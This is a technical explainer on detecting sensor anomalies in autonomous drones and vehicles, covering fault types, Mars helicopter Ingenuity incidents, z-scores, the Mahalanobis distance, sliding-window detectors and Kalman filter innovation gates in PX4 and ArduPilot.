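# Anomaly detection on multi-sensor readings for autonomous drones and vehicles

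## What the sensors report and what counts as abnormal

Anomaly detection software on a vehicle compares current sensor readings with a record of how those readings behave in normal operation, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. A human pilot does something similar when they notice that a gauge has stuck or that the aircraft handles oddly. An autonomous drone or car may have nobody aboard to notice such problems, so the software has to check the readings continuously.

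### The sensors

PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot for drones, requires an accelerometer, a gyroscope, a magnetometer and a barometer, according to its *Sensor Hardware & Setup*. The accelerometer measures acceleration and the gyroscope measures the rate of rotation. The two usually share a housing, called the inertial measurement unit (IMU). The magnetometer is a compass, and the barometer gives altitude from air pressure. PX4 also requires GPS or another positioning system for all its automatic modes. Range sensors, which measure the distance to the ground or to an obstacle, are optional.

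No single sensor gives an autopilot enough information to fly a drone. The autopilot can estimate position by integrating acceleration twice, but a constant accelerometer error *b* causes a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*, which is 90 metres after one minute if *b* = 0.05 m/s². PX4 therefore combines its sensors in an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the vehicle's position, orientation and velocity and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The autopilot controls the drone using the filter's output, called the state estimate, which can be wrong even when every sensor works.

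Ordinary surroundings also disturb sensors that have nothing wrong with them. Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026), in *UAV-SEAD*, a collection of 1,396 real drone flights, describe the usual causes:

| Sensor | What it measures | What disturbs it |
|---|---|---|
| IMU | Acceleration and rate of rotation | Vibration of the frame |
| GPS | Global position, velocity, time | Signals reflected off buildings; radio interference |
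| Barometer | Altitude, from air pressure | Sudden weather changes; airflow from rotors |
| Magnetometer | Heading | Electromagnetic interference |
| Downward range sensor | Height above the ground | Water or glass below; too much height |

A self-driving car carries an IMU and GPS too, along with wheel-speed sensors, which count each wheel's rotations and read too high when a wheel spins on ice. But most of its data comes from outward-facing sensors. The sixth-generation system of the robotaxi company Waymo has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, whose overlapping fields of view reach up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). Cameras depend on light from the scene and capture colour and text, such as traffic lights and road signs. Lidar emits laser beams and builds a three-dimensional point cloud from their reflections, by day or night. Radar measures distance and velocity in any light and in severe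 weather. The company says lidar and radar maintain perception when conditions limit a camera's view (Waymo, 2026).

The IMU, GPS, barometer, magnetometer and wheel-speed sensors measure the vehicle itself, while cameras, lidar and radar measure its surroundings. This difference matters for anomaly detection because physics constrains the first group's readings more tightly. Those sensors all respond to the motion of one body, so a climb has to appear in both the barometer reading and the GPS altitude. The surroundings can vary much more. An empty motorway and a crowded junction are both normal, so a record of normal operation must include both. A few sensors respond to both the vehicle's motion and its surroundings. For example, the reading of a downward range sensor changes when the drone climbs or when it crosses the edge of a roof.

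### Fault, anomaly, failure and out-of-distribution condition

A *fault* is a defect in a component, such as a sensor whose output has frozen. An *anomaly* is a reading, or a combination of readings, that does not fit the record of normal operation. A *failure* is the loss of a function that the vehicle needs, such as the ability to hold its altitude. Kabaoglu and Sariel distinguish the three terms similarly, and add that an anomaly can give early warning of a failure but need not lead to one. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) condition differs from the data that engineers used to build a detector or a driving or flying model. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed precise definition of this last term.

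None of the four implies any of the others. Most of the examples that show this come from Ingenuity, the small NASA helicopter that flew 72 times on Mars between 2021 and 2024.

In 2022 the helicopter Ingenuity had a fault that did not cause a failure. Its inclinometer, a pair of accelerometers that sensed the direction of gravity before take-off, stopped working. NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction* describes a software patch that intercepted the inclinometer's garbage data and substituted values computed from the IMU. Ingenuity then flew 179 metres on Flight 29, according to Space Explored's *Ingenuity makes flight 29 after fixing a dead sensor* (2022).

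On its sixth flight, in May 2021, the Mars helicopter Ingenuity had an in-flight anomaly but landed safely. About 54 seconds after take-off, a glitch lost one navigation image and left every later image with an inaccurate timestamp. The navigation software kept correcting for errors that did not exist, and the helicopter tilted back and forth by more than 20 degrees. It landed about 5 metres from the intended spot. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* credits the safe landing to the margin for error, including timing errors, that engineers had built into the flight controller, and to their decision to ignore camera images in the last moments of descent.

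Ingenuity's last flight, Flight 72, failed, but investigators did not blame a broken sensor. The helicopter estimated its velocity by tracking pebbles and other features on the ground, and its designers expected the terrain to be flat and well textured. In January 2024 it was flying over steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. Around 20 seconds after take-off, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track, and the helicopter hit the slope with too much sideways speed and broke its rotor blades. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) presents this as the most likely of several scenarios that fit the data. Four weeks earlier, on Flight 70, Ingenuity had crossed the widest stretch of featureless sand it ever flew over and only had a rough landing, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024).

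Faults and anomalies do not always occur together. A damaged range sensor that can no longer measure beyond 10 metres still reads correctly while the drone flies at 5 metres, so the fault causes no anomaly until the drone climbs above 10 metres. A working GPS receiver between tall buildings can show a sudden jump in position because the signal has bounced off a wall, which is an anomaly without a fault.

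The sand ripples were outside the terrain that Ingenuity's designers had planned for, which is different from being outside a model's training data. A vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions engineers design it for, such as road types, weather and wind speeds. Training data covers only part of that domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the gap with a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. A model can also fail to learn a sign because developers tuned the training for the best overall score.

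The three signs call for different safeguards. A check on operating conditions, such as whether the car is in Europe and the rain is within limits, catches the Chinese sign but not the other two. A comparison with the training data may flag the rare sign, but it will probably miss the sign that the model misreads because of how it was tuned, since that sign looks familiar. Aviation regulators have begun to write the division into their rules. The European agency EASA separates the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of its AI component. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025) finds, however, that EASA gives developers no guidance on defining either one.

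A vehicle can also drift out of distribution without leaving its design domain. Let *x* be a model's input and *y* what the model should predict from it. If a delivery drone's vision model was trained on daytime images and the drone flies at night, *p*(*x*), the distribution of inputs, changes, while *p*(*y*|*x*), the relation between an image and its contents, stays the same. Motor wear instead changes the relation between input and output, because the same command gradually produces less thrust. Sinha and colleagues warn that a learned model of the drone's motion can then become dangerously inaccurate. To have a chance of catching the wear, a detector must record the drone's response as well as the command. Faults can also produce out-of-distribution inputs. Hodge and colleagues list blurred camera images, a degrading sensor mount that lets in vibration, and a temperature in Celsius where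 the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit.

### Kinds of anomaly and kinds of sensor fault

Suppose a drone climbs from 40 to 60 metres and its barometric altimeter freezes at 40. GPS shows the climb; the altimeter does not.

A *point anomaly* is a single value far outside anything in the record, as an altimeter reading of 4,000 metres would be. A simple limit on each sensor catches those. A *contextual anomaly* is a value that is acceptable in itself but invalid in its circumstances. The altimeter's reading of 40 metres is one, because GPS puts the drone at 60. The drone flies at 40 metres every day, so no limit on the altimeter alone will flag the reading. A *collective anomaly* is a set of readings that are each normal but abnormal together. The altimeter's output over the whole climb is one, since a working barometer always fluctuates a little and this one has returned the identical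 number for ten seconds.

The last two categories overlap, and Kabaoglu and Sariel label several of their examples as both. Their illustration of a collective anomaly, altitude rising while thrust falls, spans two sensors rather than a stretch of time. One of their logged flights closely resembles the frozen altimeter but has a different cause. The autopilot's altitude estimate stayed flat while the thrust swung up and down and the range sensor showed the drone's height changing. The range sensor was right, but the Kalman filter had discarded its readings as outliers. A detector that monitors only the state estimate or only the raw sensors can't compare the two.

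Sensor faults come in four common forms. Let *x*(*t*) be the true value at time *t*, *n*(*t*) the sensor's ordinary noise, and *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *n*(*t*) the healthy reading.

- **Frozen (or stuck):** *y*(*t*) keeps the value it had at the moment *t*₀ when the fault began, whatever *x*(*t*) does. The flicker vanishes, which is often the earliest clue.
- **Drifting:** *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *n*(*t*) + *r*(*t* − *t*₀), an error that grows at a rate *r*. An altimeter drifting by 0.1 metres a second is 6 metres out after a minute, and at no instant does its reading do anything odd.
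- **Jumping:** *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *n*(*t*) + *b*, where an offset *b* appears all at once. The jump is conspicuous for one sample. If the offset persists, later readings again look smooth.
- **Noisy:** the average stays correct while the spread of *n*(*t*) increases.

Frozen and drifting sensors are considered hard to detect because their values stay plausible. A slow enough drift can also go undetected if the detector defines normal by the last few minutes of readings, because the drifting values become part of that baseline.

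The form of an error is also not enough to identify its cause. In another flight from the same collection, the estimated sideways position drifted and then jumped back to zero, with no matching change in the drone's roll or pitch. Kabaoglu and Sariel think poor tuning of the filter is a more likely cause than a sensor fault, even though the error looks like sensor drift followed by a jump.

### Why detectors learn normal operation

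Hodge and colleagues report that detectors trained on labelled normal and abnormal data tend to outperform the alternatives, but labelled anomalies are hard to collect. Kabaoglu and Sariel estimate that a drone may have to make hundreds of flights before one anomaly occurs naturally, and reproducing an anomaly in the air can cause an accident. (Anomalies are much more common in their own logs, many of which date from the drones' development.) The other drone datasets they review contain anomalies produced deliberately by cutting propellers, spoofing sensors or triggering software failures, often in simulation. A classifier trained on such data learns the faults that somebody thought to inject.

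Normal operation, by contrast, is plentiful and safe to record, so engineers usually train the detector on normal data alone and keep the few known anomalies for testing. A detector trained this way can catch faults that nobody foresaw. In its guidance on autonomous underwater gliders, the University of York's *Identifying sensing deviations* lists 100,000 samples of normal operation for training, another 100,000 for choosing the detector's settings, and 43,000 for a test that included seven different anomalies.

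A detector built this way measures unfamiliarity, which is only loosely related to danger, so a harmless manoeuvre missing from the training flights will set it off. It also depends on clean training data. If a magnetometer drifted during one of the supposedly normal flights, the detector will treat that drift as normal.

### From reading to response

The frozen altimeter shows the steps that lead to an alarm. The altimeter reads 40 metres and GPS reads 60, while acceleration and thrust are the same as in any climb. The detector reduces these readings to an *anomaly score*, a single number for how far the whole set lies from normal. The score is high here because, in the record, the two altitudes rise and fall together. The detector then compares the score with a *threshold*, above which it raises the alarm. A low threshold catches the frozen altimeter within a few metres of climb but will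 also produce alarms in gusty weather.

At this point the system has detected only an inconsistency. An altimeter stuck at 40 metres and a GPS altitude reading that drifts upwards produce the same disagreement between the two sensors. *Isolation* means finding which sensor or component is responsible, and here it requires data from another source, such as the range sensor or the accelerometers.

Some anomalies also indicate which way to move. An abnormally short reading from a range sensor on a drone's left side is a reason to move right rather than left, whereas a faulty altimeter gives no reason to prefer either direction. The short reading is only useful for this if it comes from a real obstacle, so the drone must rule out a sensor defect before choosing a direction. Finally, the drone responds to the anomaly. It might drop the altimeter from its calculations and continue with GPS, slow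 down, call a remote operator, or seek a minimal risk condition, the stable state (usually a stop or a landing) for a vehicle that cannot continue safely.

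## Measuring how far a set of readings lies from normal

The simplest anomaly score is the *z-score*, a reading's distance from its normal mean in standard deviations. Suppose a hovering drone's barometer averages μ = 40 metres with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 metres. A reading *x* of 41.5 metres then has a z-score of

*z* = (*x* − μ)/σ = (41.5 − 40)/0.5 = 3.

The z-score has no units, so engineers can apply the same limit to readings in metres, degrees and volts. A common limit is three standard deviations either side of the mean. If a sensor's normal readings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 0.27% of them fall outside that limit.

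A false-alarm rate of 0.27% is low for one sensor, but it adds up over many. For 20 independent Gaussian sensors, the probability that all of them stay within their limits is 0.9973²⁰, or 0.947. About 5.3% of normal samples therefore trigger an alarm, which at ten samples a second means roughly one every two seconds. Widening each limit from 3 to about 4.1 standard deviations reduces the rate to 0.1% of normal samples, but a fault must then be about a third larger to be detected.

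Separate limits also miss faults that show only when sensors are compared, like the frozen altimeter. If two altimeters are checked separately, any pair of readings inside a rectangle passes. In normal flight the two readings rise and fall together, so they stay within a narrow diagonal strip of that rectangle. A pair with one reading high and the other low can therefore pass both checks even though no normal flight would produce it.

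### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance replaces the rectangle with an ellipse fitted to the record. To see how it works, take two altimeters with z-scores *z*₁ and *z*₂ and correlation ρ. Adding the squares of the two z-scores would count their shared information twice. Their sum and their difference, however, are uncorrelated. The sum has variance 2(1 + ρ) and the difference has variance 2(1 − ρ), so dividing each square by its variance puts the two on the same scale:

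*D*² = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / 2(1 + ρ) + (*z*₁ − *z*₂)² / 2(1 − ρ)

Suppose the correlation is 0.9, and one altimeter reads 1.5 standard deviations above its mean while the other reads 1.5 below. Each is well within its own three-sigma limit. Their sum is 0 and their difference is 3, so *D*² = 0 + 9/0.2 = 45. If both read +1.5, the sum is 3 and the difference is 0, so *D*² = 9/3.8 = 2.37.

For *n* sensors the formula is

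*D*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**),

where **x** lists the current readings, **μ** lists their normal means, and **Σ** is the covariance matrix, which holds each sensor's variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. Multiplying by the inverse of **Σ** does what the sum and difference did for two altimeters. It breaks the readings into *n* uncorrelated combinations and divides each by its own normal spread.

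If the readings are Gaussian, *D*² is a sum of *n* independent squared z-scores, so it follows the chi-square distribution with *n* degrees of freedom. For two sensors, the share of normal samples with *D*² above *c* is e^(−*c*/2), so 99.9% of normal samples fall below a threshold of −2 ln 0.001 = 13.8. The disagreeing altimeters score 45, and fewer than one normal sample in five billion would score that high. By comparison, 31% would score more than 2.37. The score is the same whichever altimeter reads high, so it does not show which one is faulty.

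Separate limits sometimes catch faults that the Mahalanobis distance misses. If both altimeters read +3.5, each breaks its own limit, but *D*² is 12.9, just under the threshold, because the two agree. Combining unrelated sensors also makes a fault in one of them harder to detect. With 20 uncorrelated sensors, the 99.9% threshold rises to 45.3, and the 19 healthy ones contribute about 19 on average. The faulty sensor has to contribute the other 26, so it must be about 5.1 standard deviations from its mean. Separate limits with the same overall false alarm rate would catch it at 4.1. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore most useful for small groups of sensors whose readings normally move together.

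### What breaks the method

The chi-square threshold is correct only for Gaussian data. In *Time-Series Anomaly Classification for Launch Vehicle Propulsion Systems*, Engelstad, Darr and colleagues (2026) simulated a ground system that pressurises a rocket's propellant tank, where opening and closing valves puts sharp bends in the pressure and temperature curves. They found that 99% of the normal data fell within a distance that was often 30% or 40% greater than Gaussian theory predicts, so they set their threshold from the normal simulations instead.

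Real flight data can depart much further from the theory. *Detecting Anomalies in Unmanned Vehicles Using the Mahalanobis Distance* (Lin, Khalastchi and Kaminka, 2010) applied the distance to two correlated sensors on a commercial uncrewed aircraft. The threshold was a distance *D* of 15, yet 0.71% of the samples from a normal flight exceeded it. If the readings from the two sensors were Gaussian, 0.71% of samples would exceed a distance of only 3.1.

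Data can be non-Gaussian because the record mixes several kinds of flight. If a drone spends half its time hovering and half cruising at 15 metres a second, its mean speed is 7.5 metres a second. A reading of 7.5 then gets the lowest possible score, although the drone hardly ever flies at that speed. Lin and colleagues found that distances from normal at the start and end of a flight were large enough to count as anomalies, and they proposed a separate definition of normal for each flight mode.

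The covariance matrix can also be *singular*, which means it has no inverse. This happens when some combination of sensors never varies in the record, for example because two channels carry the same signal or one sensor's output stays constant. A nearly singular matrix is more dangerous because the formula still returns a number. If the two altimeters had a correlation of 0.999, a disagreement of 0.2 standard deviations would give *D*² = 20 and raise an alarm over what might be a rounding error. Engelstad and colleagues add a small constant to every variance before inverting the matrix. Adding 0.01 in the altimeter example lowers the score to 1.8, but it also hides any real fault that causes a disagreement of the same size.

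Estimating the covariance matrix also takes enough data. For 55 sensors the matrix has 1,540 distinct entries, and with 55 samples or fewer the estimate is singular, so it has no inverse. With 100 independent Gaussian samples an inverse exists, but errors in the entries inflate the distances. A new normal reading then has an average *D*² of 128 instead of the theoretical 55. This is above the 99.9% chi-square threshold of 93, so a typical normal reading sets off the alarm. With 2,000 samples the average falls to 57. Real flights require more samples than that, because successive readings are similar and each adds little new information. The amount of data needed grows more slowly with the number of sensors than the combinatorial rate Lin and colleagues argue for. They count every possible combination of sensor values, but a covariance matrix only requires variances and pairwise covariances.

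Faults in the training record can shift the mean and inflate the standard deviation so much that similar faults go undetected. Suppose a sensor normally has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but a fault held its reading at 10 for a tenth of the record. The record's mean is then 1 and its standard deviation 3.1, so a reading of 10 gets a z-score of 2.9 and a three-sigma limit does not flag it.

The usual remedy is to estimate the covariance robustly. One standard method, the minimum covariance determinant, searches for the subset of readings, often between half and three quarters of the record, that fits in the tightest ellipse. The FastMCD algorithm starts from small random subsets, estimates a mean and covariance from each, keeps the readings with the smallest Mahalanobis distances, and repeats until the selection stops changing. It then enlarges the best covariance matrix to compensate for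 the readings it left out, and uses the result to score every reading in the record. In the example above, the mean returns to about 0 and the standard deviation to about 1, so the stuck value of 10 scores about 10.

In *Sensor anomaly detection*, a worked example in the documentation for the robustcov software package, FastMCD finds every fault injected into simulated sensor data and raises no false alarms. But the developers designed those faults to be visible, and they warn that the method needs refitting when sensors drift or the operating regime changes. FastMCD also fails once faults make up about half the record, and it can discard rare but normal manoeuvres. If landings make up 2% of a record, for example, it may leave them out, and the detector will then raise an alarm at every landing.

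### Choosing which sensors to compare

Lin and colleagues tested how much the choice of sensors matters. Their aircraft reported 56 quantities, including air data, attitude and engine temperatures. A data-mining program searched one normal flight, flight A, for quantities whose values depended on each other, and the researchers used the two most strongly related. They compared this pair with a set of four related quantities and with several unrelated ones they picked by hand. The table gives the false alarm rate as a share of normal samples.

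| Flight | Two related sensors | Four related sensors | Unrelated sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, normal (also the record of normal) | 0.71% | 3.97% | 2.06% |
| B, normal | 0.17% | 1.19% | 34.29% |
| C, with one sensor fault | 0.10% | 21.81% | 60.17% |

The unrelated sensors performed acceptably on flight A and badly on the other two, which suggests that the change of flight caused the problem. Flights can differ in speed, height or load, so a sensor's ordinary values on flight B may never have occurred on flight A, but the relation between two altitude sensors is the same on both. The experiment covers one aircraft and one hand-picked set of unrelated sensors, so the exact percentages will not carry over to other vehicles.

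With the two related sensors, the detector flagged 59 of the 64 samples in which a faulty sensor's output dropped to zero. It missed a sensor that froze at a plausible value. Lin and colleagues then replaced each reading with its change since the previous sample, and the detector found the frozen sensor, but only at the end of the fault.

Choosing the sensors before the flight has two drawbacks. The first is computing time. Khalastchi (2010), in *Anomaly Detection in Unmanned Vehicles*, reports that the data-mining program needed three days to process the data of a small ground robot. The second is that correlations change during flight. With the wings level, moving an aircraft's elevator raises or lowers the nose and so changes the altitude, but in a steep bank the same movement mostly changes the heading.

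### Relearning normal during the flight

Khalastchi, Kaminka and colleagues (2011), in *Online Anomaly Detection in Unmanned Vehicles*, addressed both drawbacks with a detector that learns everything from the most recent readings. It repeats these steps for every new sample:

1. **Update the sliding window.** The detector keeps the last *m* samples and treats them all as normal.
2. **Convert readings to z-scored differences.** It subtracts each sensor's previous reading from its current one, then expresses the result as a z-score relative to the differences in the window.
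3. **Group the sensors.** It calculates the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between every pair of sensors. Each sensor's group contains all the sensors whose correlation with it is stronger than a set cut-off, in either direction. There are as many groups as sensors, and they can overlap.
4. **Set a threshold for each group.** The threshold is the largest Mahalanobis distance of any sample in the window, using only that group's sensors.
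5. **Score the new sample.** If its distance exceeds the threshold in any group, the detector raises an alarm.

The second step uses changes in the readings, because these can be related even when the values are not. An aircraft's height does not determine its speed, but an aircraft that dives gains speed as it loses height. Raw differences between samples a fraction of a second apart are small and noisy, and the z-score puts them on a common scale. In one simulated flight, the control for the ailerons (the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft) barely moved while the roll angle changed a lot. After this conversion, the two signals showed a similar ripple, and the correlation test could match them.

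The fourth step avoids the Gaussian assumption, but it ties the false alarm rate to the length of the window. If samples were independent, the distance of a new normal sample would exceed the largest of *m* earlier distances about once in *m* + 1 samples. With a window of 100, roughly 1% of normal samples would trigger a false alarm in each group, and a vehicle with 20 sensors has up to 20 different groups.

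*Online data-driven anomaly detection in autonomous robots* (Khalastchi, Kalech and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the Mahalanobis distance with a simulated aircraft whose altimeter froze during a climb. Before the fault, the distance for the altimeter and GPS altitudes together was 0.8. It grew to 23.47 as the GPS altitude rose and the altimeter reading did not, then returned to 0.81 once the altimeter recovered.

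### How well the detector performed

The 2011 experiments used three sets of data:

| | Uncrewed aircraft | Vacuum-cleaning robot | FlightGear flight simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Real | Real | Simulated |
| Faults | Simulated | Real | Simulated |
| Runs | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Length of a run | 2,100 s | 96 s | 660 s |
| Quantities monitored | 55 | 25 | 23 |
| Samples per second | 4 | 10 | 4 |
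| Faults per run | 1 | 1 | 4 to 6 |

On the aircraft, one sensor's value fell in the first flight and another sensor froze in the second. The researchers tied the robot to a heavy cart with a string, which slowed it in one run and stopped it in the other. In FlightGear, they injected faults at random times into the airspeed indicator, the altimeter and the magnetic compass.

The detector caught every fault in the 15 FlightGear flights and falsely flagged 6.4% of normal samples. Catching every fault is less impressive than it looks, because Khalastchi and colleagues counted a fault as detected if the detector flagged at least one sample during it. Each fault lasted 35 seconds, or 140 samples, so a detector that flagged 6.4% of samples at random would catch a fault 99.99% of the time. The researchers also chose the correlation cut-off, 0.5, because it gave the best results on these same 15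 flights.

A second test is better evidence that the score responds to faults. In the 2014 article, Khalastchi and colleagues used the known fault times to choose the highest threshold that still caught every fault. The FlightGear false alarm rate then fell to 0.0013, or about three false alarms a flight. Random scores with a threshold chosen the same way would produce about 30. Because the threshold was chosen after the fact, 0.0013 is the lowest rate the score could have achieved on those flights while catching every fault. A real vehicle cannot choose its threshold that way, and the detector's own thresholds gave a rate of 0.064.

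The researchers also tried simpler versions of the detector on the FlightGear flights to see which steps mattered:

| Record of normal | Sensor groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete earlier flight | None: all sensors together | Flagged every sample |
| Sliding window | None: all sensors together | Very few false alarms, but missed most faults |
| Complete earlier flight | Fixed before the flight | Flagged most samples using raw readings; missed faults using filtered ones |
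| Sliding window | Fixed before the flight | Almost no false alarms using filtered readings, but missed some faults |
| Sliding window | Recalculated during the flight | Caught every fault, with 6.4% false alarms |

The version that compared all the sensors with the full record of a different flight was useless, and z-scoring or differencing the data did not help. Khalastchi and colleagues explain that a sample from a new flight is very unlikely to resemble anything in the old one. Near-singularity may have made this worse, since some combinations of the 23 sensors probably hardly vary within one flight, and the distance magnifies any change in them. Using a sliding window removed the difference between flights, but when the sensors were not grouped, readings from unrelated sensors hid the faults.

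The tests mainly compared the Mahalanobis detector with the local outlier factor, which compares how densely past readings cluster around the new reading with how densely they cluster around its nearest neighbours. The local outlier factor produces a score without a threshold, so the researchers chose thresholds in hindsight for both methods. The Mahalanobis detector had fewer false alarms in all three data sets. On the robot, it did better even with its own thresholds instead of those chosen in hindsight, probably because 96 seconds of data provided too few neighbours for the local outlier factor.

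Most of the Mahalanobis detector's advantage in FlightGear came from preparing the data. Khalastchi found that the local outlier factor averaged 63 false alarms a flight on raw readings and 4.5 on z-scored differences, close to the Mahalanobis detector's 3. An engineer who already has another scoring method may gain more from changing its inputs than from replacing it.

The frozen sensor on the real aircraft was barely correlated with any other sensor, so the researchers had to lower the cut-off until its group included some loosely related ones. The detector then caught the fault, but its false alarm rate rose to a little over 0.09. An operator who didn't know in advance which sensor would freeze would have had no reason to lower the cut-off. Khalastchi, Kalech and Rokach later reduced the false alarm rate on a similar set of simulated flights to 0.028 by adding information about which sensors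 depend on the same components (*Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Autonomous Systems*, 2013).

### The price of a sliding window

A sliding window adapts to a fault as it does to a new flight, because each reading enters the window one step after the detector scores it, even if the detector flagged it. Khalastchi and colleagues allow this because the window would otherwise fail to follow real changes in the flight. Khalastchi adds that an anomalous reading in the window raises the thresholds and so reduces false alarms. The higher thresholds also make the rest of the fault harder to detect.

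Slow drift is the worst case for a z-score computed over a sliding window. Suppose a sensor with noise σ drifts by *r* per sample. Once the drift has filled a window of *m* readings, the newest reading lies on average *r*(*m* + 1)/2 from the window's mean, but the drift has also increased the window's standard deviation to √(σ² + *r*²(*m*² − 1)/12). The average z-score is the first quantity divided by the second, and for a window of 100 readings it never exceeds 1.75, however fast the sensor drifts. A fast drift may still raise an alarm at the start, while most of the readings in the window predate it.

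If an altimeter drifts by 0.1 metres a second, has noise of 0.5 metres and takes four samples a second, then with a window of 100 samples its average z-score settles at about 1.4. After ten minutes the altimeter is 60 metres wrong and the detector still does not flag it. Z-scoring the differences between consecutive readings helps even less, because the drift adds the same 2.5 centimetres to every difference and subtracting the window's mean removes it.

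A longer window takes longer to absorb a drift, but it also raises the threshold, which is the largest distance in the window. Khalastchi and colleagues found that false alarms fell as the window grew, and they point out that a detector with an unlimited window would flag nothing. A very short window, however, can group unrelated sensors that happened to move together for a few seconds.

Engineers can catch slow drift by running a second check against a fixed record, if they choose a quantity that is comparable from flight to flight. The gap between the barometric and GPS altitudes is a better choice than the altitude itself, because it should stay near zero at any height if the autopilot sets both to zero at take-off. If that gap normally has a standard deviation of 3 metres, the altimeter drifting at 0.1 metres a second reaches a three-sigma limit after about 90 seconds.

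## Comparing readings with what the vehicle's motion predicts

A detector that compares readings only with past readings can mistake an ordinary manoeuvre for a fault. Suppose an aircraft's accelerometer averages 1 g in straight flight, with a standard deviation of 0.05 g from vibration and gusts. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the wings must produce lift equal to 1/cos φ times the aircraft's weight, so at 45 degrees a healthy accelerometer reads about 1.41 g. A detector built on straight flight gives that reading a z-score of 8.3 and raises an alarm.

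If the detector also receives the commanded bank angle, it can predict 1.41 g and score only the *residual*, the measured value minus the predicted one. A reading of 1.45 g in the turn then has a residual of 0.04 g, less than one standard deviation. Scoring the residual can also reveal faults that the raw z-score misses, such as an accelerometer that froze at 1 g before the turn. Its raw z-score is zero throughout, but its residual in the turn is −0.41 g, or 8.3 standard deviations.

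In *Security Analysis against Spoofing Attacks for Distributed UAVs*, Kim, Nalluri and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a simulated drone's next position from its IMU and GPS readings, but not its commands. The average error was 0.33 metres, and the detector flagged any error above 1 metre. When the drone switched to take-off, the error jumped to about 1.2 metres and caused a false alarm. The switch to landing also caused a false alarm.

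A prediction can also be based on measured motion instead of commands. Autopilots usually predict the vehicle's motion from the IMU, which measures a turn as it happens, and check the other sensors against that prediction.

### One cycle of a Kalman filter

The Kalman filter in a drone's autopilot already computes residuals to correct its estimate. For example, a drone might climb at 1 metre a second and read its barometer once a second. Its filter last estimated the altitude at 49 metres, with a variance of 0.8 m².

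1. **Predict.** The filter adds one second of climb and gets 50 metres. It also adds 0.2 m² to the variance to allow for errors in the motion model, which makes 1 m².
2. **Compare.** The barometer reads 53 metres, so the residual is 3 metres. Kalman filter documentation calls this the *innovation*.
3. **Divide by the expected spread.** Both the prediction and the barometer contribute to the residual. If the barometer's noise has a standard deviation of 2 metres, the residual's variance is 1 + 4 = 5 m² and its standard deviation is 2.24 metres. The residual is therefore 1.34 standard deviations.
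4. **Accept or reject.** With a limit, or *gate*, of five standard deviations, the filter accepts any residual up to 11.2 metres. It moves its estimate by a fraction of the residual equal to the prediction's share of the variance, here 1/5. The new estimate is 50.6 metres, and its variance is 0.8 m² again.

A barometer reading of 65 metres would give a residual of 15 metres, or 6.7 standard deviations. The filter would reject it and keep the prediction of 50 metres. But without a correction, the variance grows by 0.2 m² a second, so the gate widens. After about 21 seconds of rejections, the filter would accept the same 15-metre error.

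For several measurements at once, the filter computes

**ν** = **y** − **Hx̂**,  **S** = **HPH**ᵀ + **R**,  NIS = **ν**ᵀ**S**⁻¹**ν**.

Here **y** holds the measurements, **x̂** is the predicted state, and **H** converts that state into the readings it should produce. **P** is the covariance of the prediction error and **R** is the covariance of the sensor noise. The last quantity, the *normalised innovation squared* (NIS), is the squared Mahalanobis distance with residuals in place of readings. If the filter's model and noise settings are right, the NIS follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per measurement. A GPS position has two horizontal components, so the 99.9% threshold is again 13.8.

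A filter can also test its measurements one at a time. *Tightly Coupled GNSS/INS Integration with Robust Sequential Kalman Filter* does this by setting a limit on each residual's z-score. The limit is 3.29 for a false alarm rate of 0.1% of normal samples.

### Gates on drones now in use

PX4 uses the IMU only to make predictions, so the IMU has no gate. Every other measurement has to pass a gate whose width the user can set in standard deviations. The default in PX4's source code is five for GPS position, GPS velocity and height. With Gaussian residuals, a gate that wide would reject fewer than one good measurement in a million.

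PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, log a test ratio that compares each residual with its limit. The filter rejects a measurement when its ratio is above 1. With good sensors, the ratio typically stays below 0.3 in flight, according to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*.

An autopilot cannot reject GPS readings for long, because even a one-degree error in the estimated tilt makes 0.17 m/s² of gravity look like sideways acceleration. The position predicted from the IMU is then wrong by 4 metres after seven seconds and by over 300 metres after a minute. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* explains that the filter resets its position and velocity to the GPS values if a GPS glitch lasts too long, usually about seven seconds.

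The reset corrects a prediction that has drifted, but it does harm if the GPS is faulty. In its default mode, PX4 also resets to GPS if it has no other source of horizontal position. According to its documentation, switching GPS on mid-flight while the data are faulty will move the estimate to the faulty position, which is "potentially dangerous". An alternative mode labels such data faulty and continues without GPS, as long as the drone has another source of position or velocity, such as an airspeed sensor.

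A gate can also reject a correct reading. When a drone flies up a slope at a constant height above the ground, its range sensor reading stays the same while the accelerometers register a climb. PX4 then rejects the range data. After five seconds of disagreement, it resets its height estimate to the range sensor's reading if that sensor is its only height source. If other height sources are active, it marks the range sensor as faulty.

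ArduPilot also uses the test ratios as an alarm. If two of the three ratios for compass, position and velocity exceed a threshold for one second, a drone in an autonomous mode lands by default. ArduPilot provides the log of a real case in which interference, probably from a radio tower, corrupted the GPS data. The drone began to land soon after the position and velocity ratios passed 0.8.

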